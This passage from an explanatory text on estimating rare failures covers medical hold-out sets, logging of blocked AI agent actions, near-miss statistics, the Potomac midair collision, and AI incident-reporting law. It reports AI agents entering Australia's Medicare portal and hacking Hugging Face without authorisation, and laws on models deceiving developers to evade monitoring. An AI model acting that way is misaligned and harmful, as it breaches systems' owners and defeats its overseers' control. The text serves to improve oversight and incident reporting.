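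Data recorded before the alarm was introduced are unaffected by it, and storing them costs almost nothing. But they go out of date as patients and treatments change, and they reflect the care patients received at the time. In the pneumonia study, for example, asthma already looked protective before anyone had deployed a model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study in which retraining on the full history maintained performance better than updating on recent data alone.

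Small randomised exceptions give the most direct evidence about current risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a *hold-out set* of randomly chosen patients for whom the hospital calculates no risk score. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Women in the hold-out set would get the best care available without the score, and developers would train the next version on these women's outcomes.

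A hold-out set measures risk under ordinary care. It would not have corrected the asthma rule, because doctors would still have sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. Measuring these patients' risk without intensive care would require doctors to withhold it.

### The objection to withholding protection

Suppose the hospital in the worked example withholds the alarm for 50 of its 1,000 high-risk patients, and none of the 50 gets treatment without it. About 15 will die instead of 3. The estimated risk will be 30%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that such patients belong above the 10% threshold. The 12 extra deaths are far fewer than the 240 expected if retraining switches the alarm off, but they occur among patients the hospital knew how to protect.

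Ansari and colleagues object that once an alarm is part of standard care, withholding it may endanger patients or unfairly deprive them of attention. The better the alarm works, the stronger this objection becomes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) also considers patients' autonomy, which in practice means asking whether they have agreed to take part.

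Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to hold anyone out also harms patients, because everyone then gets an outdated or biased score. Under their assumptions, the total harm from errors grows at least in proportion to the population without a hold-out set. With a hold-out set and more frequent updates in larger populations, it can grow as slowly as the population to the power of 2/3, so a population ten times as large would have about 4.6 times the harm. They accept that the argument fails when leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and consider hold-out sets easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay.

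The reply is convincing only if the risk changes over time and no other data would do. Otherwise, the records from before the alarm are enough. A hospital that has to introduce an alarm ward by ward can also randomise the order, which provides a comparison group without withholding anything the hospital could have offered. For a deadly condition with an effective treatment, the objection should prevail, and the hospital should accept a less certain estimate.

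### What to log when something stops an AI system

Unlike doctors, software developers can often replay a blocked action in an isolated copy of the system, but only if they kept enough information. Suppose one AI agent proposes a harmful action once in every 1,000 actions, and a filter stops 99.9% of those harmful actions. Another agent proposes a harmful action once in every million and has no filter. Each causes about one failure per million actions, so they look the same in a log of failures. But if the filter's success rate drops to 99%, the first agent will fail ten times as often.

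A useful log would contain:

1. The action exactly as the agent proposed it, with the instructions, files and tool results it had at the time.
2. The versions of the agent and the filter, and any periods when the filter was off.
3. Who or what stopped the action, the reason given at the time, and any risk score and threshold.
4. What happened instead, including whether the agent stopped, asked for help or tried another route.
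5. The total number of proposed actions, including those that nobody blocked.
6. The results of replaying or reviewing a random sample of blocked actions, to find out how many would have caused harm.
7. The same review for a random sample of allowed actions, to look for harm that the filter missed.
8. Which human reviewer handled each case. If the developer assigns cases at random, differences in strictness can provide evidence, as they do with judges.

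Developers who train on these records should mark the blocked actions so that a dangerous proposal does not appear to have had a safe outcome.

Suppose the filter blocks 2,000 of the first agent's million actions. The developer replays a random 200 of the blocked actions, and 100 cause harm. About 1,000 of the 2,000 would therefore have been harmful, so the agent proposes about one harmful action in every 1,000, with a relative error of about 7%. This rate describes the agent's behavior with the filter in place. A block also cuts a sequence of actions short. If the blocked step is harmless and the damage would have come three steps later, the developer has to let the replay continue to find it.

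## Near misses and why reports undercount them

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a failure but did not, because of chance or a late intervention. The blocked actions in the last section are one kind. A policy that almost never fails may still have near misses every week, so safety managers often count those instead. The count can measure danger only if near misses have a stable, known relation to failures and the people counting know what share of near misses they see.

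### From near misses to a failure rate

Write c for the number of failures per near miss. Then

failures per year = near misses per year × c

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has 400 near misses a year, and past records show one injury for every 200 near misses. The expected number of injuries is 2 a year. A count of 400 has a relative error of 5%, while a count of 2 has a relative error of 71%. But estimating the injury rate from near misses also requires c, the ratio of injuries to near misses. If the past records contain only four injuries, c is uncertain by about 50%, and so is the estimated injury rate, however many near misses the fleet logs.

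Near misses don't solve the shortage of failures if c, the ratio of failures to near misses, has to be estimated from the same policy's failures. They help when c can be estimated from something else, such as physics or a similar fleet with a worse record. They also help someone who only wants to know the trend, because if c is constant, failures halve when near misses halve, whatever the value of c.

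A safeguard that acts late changes c. Suppose engineers fit the robots with a better emergency brake that prevents half the injuries. The fleet will then have about 401 near misses and 1 injury a year, so the danger has halved while the near-miss count has risen slightly.

The best-known value of c comes from Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety programmes treated this ratio as a law and assumed that fewer minor accidents would mean proportionally fewer deaths. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, objects that nobody can find the original data and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Heinrich applied the ratio to similar accidents, not to everything that goes wrong at a site.

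On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out and killed 11 people, managers were on the oil rig to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. They could infer little about the well from how rarely workers slipped or fell. A ratio of near misses to failures is therefore plausible only within one type of accident, and even then an evaluator has to measure it.

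### Extrapolating from close encounters

Traffic engineers can avoid relying on a fixed ratio by measuring how close each near miss came to a crash. When two cars' paths cross, the *post-encroachment time* is the time between the first car leaving the crossing point and the second reaching it, so it is zero or less in a crash.

The method uses extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics that Jones and colleagues used to forecast a language model's worst query. The engineer picks a threshold, say 1 second, and records by how much each close encounter falls short of it. For a strict enough threshold, the shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

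P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and ξ sets how quickly very large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A crash is a shortfall of one second.

Suppose a camera records 200 encounters a week below the threshold, or 10,400 a year, and σ is 0.1 seconds. The forecast depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Chance that a close encounter is a crash | Crashes per year |
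|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | zero | 0 |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 3.1 |

With the 200 encounters in a week of film, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, which is too large to rule out any row. A year of film reduces the standard error to 0.01. If σ is known and the best estimate of ξ is zero, the forecast is then about 0.15 to 1.1 crashes a year. Counting only the crashes in that year would most likely give 0 or 1, so the close encounters add information.

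In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) applied the method to right-angle crashes at intersections with traffic lights. They filmed each intersection for eight hours and found a promising relation between the forecasts and past crashes, but concluded that precise forecasts would take weeks of observation.

The method assumes that crashes are extreme versions of ordinary close encounters. That is reasonable for drivers who misjudge a gap. But drivers who are looking at a phone and never brake may cause crashes without causing proportionately many encounters with half a second to spare, and the forecast will then be too low.

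### What a count of reports measures

A camera sees every encounter in its view, but many counts of near misses depend on people noticing an event and choosing to report it:

reports = events × share detected × share reported

Suppose a company installs better sensors and persuades its staff to report more of what they see:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1,000 | 500 |
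| Share detected | 20% | 60% |
| Share reported, once detected | 50% | 70% |
| Reports | 100 | 210 |

Reports of near misses can double while the danger halves if people become four times as likely to report each one. A manager who knew what share of near misses was reported in each period could divide each period's reports by that share to recover the true numbers. Without those shares, the manager can't tell whether the rise in reports comes from more danger or better reporting.

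A second, independent monitor allows an estimate of the share detected. Suppose one monitor finds 60 near misses and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second monitor found 20 of the first one's 60, or a third. If it finds a third of all near misses, its 50 imply a total of 150:

total = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

Together, the monitors found 90 different events. The estimated total is about 150, with a standard error of about 20, so both monitors missed about 60. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then catching a second sample.

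The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to miss the same events. If both monitors read logs and another 100 near misses were never logged, the true total is 250 but the estimate is still 150. The estimate is too high if the monitors tend to detect different events. With only 5 events in common, the formula would give 600. The best pair of monitors therefore works by unrelated means, such as radar and pilots' reports.

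The calculation also requires someone to recognise when two records describe the same event. Removing names, times and places from reports makes people more willing to file them but makes this matching harder.

Late reports cause another undercount in the most recent months. Suppose a developer has found 12 near misses from the last quarter, and in earlier quarters only 40% of the eventual total had been found by this stage. The best estimate of the last quarter's total is then 12/0.4, or 30. Without this correction, the latest quarter will nearly always look safer than the ones before it.

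### Blame, immunity and luck

People have good reasons to keep quiet about a near miss, especially if they caused it. The main one is fear of punishment, which American aviation has tried to remove since 1976, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a crash in Washington, describes the system. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding them to a public database. Regulations bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone. Under a separate FAA policy, people who report an accidental violation within ten days usually escape the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Accidents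 and crimes are exceptions.

This immunity gives pilots a strong reason to file a report when they have broken a rule and fear that someone noticed, but pilots who followed every rule and still passed close to another aircraft gain nothing from it. The share of incidents reported therefore depends on legal risk as well as danger, and NASA warns users not to use the database to estimate how common a problem is.

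People may also fail to see a near miss as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who had heard that earlier rovers got through were more willing to take the risk.

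Some of this can be rational. People who don't know how dangerous a storm is should think it somewhat less dangerous after surviving it. But participants in the rover experiment knew the odds, so an earlier escape should have made little difference.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became less cautious about hurricanes after hearing that a house had come through earlier storms undamaged. The effect went away when the story included a sign of how close the harm had come, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car. A report that states only that nothing happened may therefore make readers less careful.

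### Fifteen thousand close encounters near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

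The final report lists many earlier warnings:

| Record of encounters near the airport | Period | Number | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of the same | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
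| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 |

The count of 85 pilots' reports and the count of 85 closest radar encounters match by coincidence. The report gives the 85 radar encounters as 0.004% of 944,179 flights, but the correct share is 0.009%. Its average of 5.6 encounters a month implies 62 months of data, but the stated period covers 86 months, which would give an average of 4.0.

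Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine. Controllers at the airport often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight, and a mile can be a comfortable distance if both crews can see each other. A fairer comparison uses the FAA's definition of a near midair collision, which includes any encounter closer than 500 feet. Radar showed 4.0 to 5.6 such encounters a month on the two routes, while pilots reported 1.5 close calls a month. If the periods are comparable, pilots reported at most about a quarter to two-fifths of the encounters closer than 500 feet.

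The most widely used automatic measure made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. It gave such instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But to avoid false alarms, the system suppresses these instructions below 900 feet during descent, and the dangerous crossings were below that height. The jet's crew heard only "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. An FAA official testified that the agency's own analyses had not marked the airport as an outlier.

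The number of encounters in the radar data alone adds nothing to what the absence of collisions already shows about the risk. By the rule of three, 85 encounters without a collision show only that fewer than 3.5% of such encounters end in one. At 26 encounters a year, that allows up to about 0.9 collisions a year, the same bound that 39 months without a collision would give without any count of encounters.

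Geometry gives a rough estimate of the missing value of c. The two aircraft would touch if they passed within about 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. If the 85 encounters had been spread evenly over the box of 1,500 by 200 feet, about 1 in 230 would have been a collision, which works out to one collision every nine years. Pilots steer away from each other, so the true rate should be lower. But even if they avoided nine collisions in ten, one would occur about every 90 years, or once in 26 million flights at this airport. American airlines had just gone almost 16 years and well over 100 million flights without a major fatal crash, so this rough calculation would have been enough to justify a warning.

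Nobody did such a calculation, although the data existed. The FAA had not used its radar records to track close encounters or helicopters flying above their altitude limits. After the crash, investigators found that about half of the 523 flights on the northern part of the helicopter route had exceeded those limits at least once. Another FAA program had automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters in the area over three years. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision.

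Fear also kept reports down. A former quality specialist at the control tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Price (2026) lists fear of retaliation among the investigation's findings in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board. The Army's record was blank partly because helicopter crews often didn't know they had set off an airliner's alarm, since nobody told them.

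But better reporting would not have been enough. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, tower controllers and helicopter operators proposed moving or closing the route, but the FAA did neither. It also rejected a proposal to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart, saying that hotspots concern movement on the ground. The reporting model should therefore also include the share of reports that lead to action, which was close to zero here.

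The FAA closed that part of the route in March 2025. The NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of them and prompt notice to everyone involved. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off alarms, which suggests that prompt notice would help and take little effort. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that the board found 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable. In November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, again called for stronger safety oversight at the airport, according to Ryan (2026), in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

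### What AI developers have to report

AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out. The main laws mostly require reports of harm that has already happened:

| Rule | Events that developers must report | Deadline | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
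| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Only the deception |
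| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours | Only the deception |

The voluntary EU code sets out how developers can meet their binding duty, under Article 55 of the Act, to report serious incidents. Under the code, these reports should include any related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A developer with many near misses but no serious incident therefore has no incident report to include them in.

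The deception clause in California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that covers an event before any harm occurs. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require a report when someone steals a model's weights without hurting anyone. It also does not require one when a model escapes its developer's control, unless the incident meets the deception clause or causes catastrophic harm.

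The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of safety controls, if these gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version adopts California's narrower definition instead.

In May 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that only the EU, California and New York required reports of AI incidents. Their list omits the federal order under which driverless-car companies file the crash reports used in the IIHS study. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could reduce the undercount if auditors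 compare a developer's internal logs with the incidents it has reported.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Eighty-four days before Australia knew

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 84 days later, on September 10. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives these dates and reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

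The model got into non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no one's personal information was believed to have been exposed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may have been affected. The government was responsible for some of the delay in informing the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

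This was a failure if "failure" means any unauthorised access to a government system, but a near miss if it means the exposure of patients' records. Unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk, California's definition would probably not have required a report of a similar event there, because nobody died or was injured.

OpenAI has since begun to publish such cases. In September it released six, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Another four cases in October brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months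 later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The 19 cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Nobody outside the company knows how many times its agents ran or what share of the incidents it detected. The cases may cluster in May and June because the agents were more dangerous then, or because later incidents had not yet come to light.

Incidents that victims discover on their own can help estimate how many the developer misses. An OpenAI agent broke into the technology company Hugging Face, and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained. If victims independently find ten incidents and the developer had already detected four of them, the developer's estimated detection rate is about 40%. This estimate is probably too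 high, because victims tend to notice conspicuous incidents, which the developer is also more likely to detect.

### Public databases and the missing denominator

Public databases rely mainly on news stories and volunteers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of the largest, which then held 657 and 905 incidents. Reporting was voluntary and carried no reward. In the smaller one, the AI Incident Database, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. The number of new entries each month therefore depends partly on how much time a few volunteers have.

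Mengesha and colleagues argue that analysts should separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people report, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. The reporting model then becomes

reports = uses × events per use × share detected × share reported

If a chatbot's use triples while its events per use fall by half, reports will rise by 50%, assuming the same share of events is reported. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", because more people each face a smaller risk. They would call it "escalating" if events per use had risen too.

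Their own example shows how unstable the counts can be. They looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database contained two such cases in 2024. For 2025, a program counted between 10,014 and 110,025 from only 12 entries. Six of those entries described individual people and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which summarised many cases. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single disclosure can therefore raise a count by thousands without any change in the danger, and a count can stay low because other companies disclose nothing.

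Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a steady bias cancels out. This is sensible when reporting habits are stable, but reporting habits for AI are changing quickly. Mengesha and colleagues also allow an analyst to conclude that the evidence supports no estimate, which is often the right answer.

### Proposals for near-miss reporting, and the objections

Dixon and Frase have proposed standard reporting forms that would cover near misses as well as harm, and Sidhu and colleagues offer a reporting template and monitoring guidelines. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for reporting systems, on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. Most importantly, the definition of a near miss should be one that two people would apply in the same way. For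 software agents, it could include any action that crossed a permission boundary, whether or not damage followed, and any harmful action that the last remaining safeguard stopped.

The more detail such a system requires, the more work it takes. Developers who already keep the logs described in the last section could count most near misses automatically and investigate only a sample, but they would still need reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

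Companies may also fear that a report will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation protects people who report, with exceptions for crimes and, in the airlines' own reporting programmes, gross negligence. This protection is easier to justify for near misses than for accidents, because a near miss usually leaves no victim who would lose the chance of compensation. But an AI developer reports on its own product and has more to gain from leaving things out than an individual pilot reporting an error. Protection should therefore cover only what a company reports promptly and in full, and a regulator should remain free to act on evidence from other sources.

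Security is a stronger reason to limit publication. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its controls could help attackers, or a future model that reads it, do the same. Developers can publish the number and type of near misses immediately, send the details to a regulator in confidence, and publish the method after they have fixed the weakness. Holding these reports makes the regulator a target for thieves, so it should collect only the technical detail it will use.

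The Washington records support the objection that reports could overwhelm the people who read them. Pilots filed 16,116 reports related to the airport in less than five years, and only 1 in 190 concerned a close call with a helicopter. Reviewers can estimate how common a familiar danger is by reading a random sample. A sample of 400 from 100,000 reports would give the share that describe the danger to within about 5 percentage points. But if only ten of the 100,000 describe a new kind of danger, the sample has a 96% chance of missing all ten. Reviewers therefore also need a program that ranks reports by severity and novelty, and someone has to check a few of the low-ranked reports.

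A near-miss count can lose its value once people use it to judge performance, because staff can lower it by reporting less, as managers at the Washington tower wanted. Regulators should instead look at the share of near misses found by automatic monitors that staff also report, which would fall if staff stayed silent.
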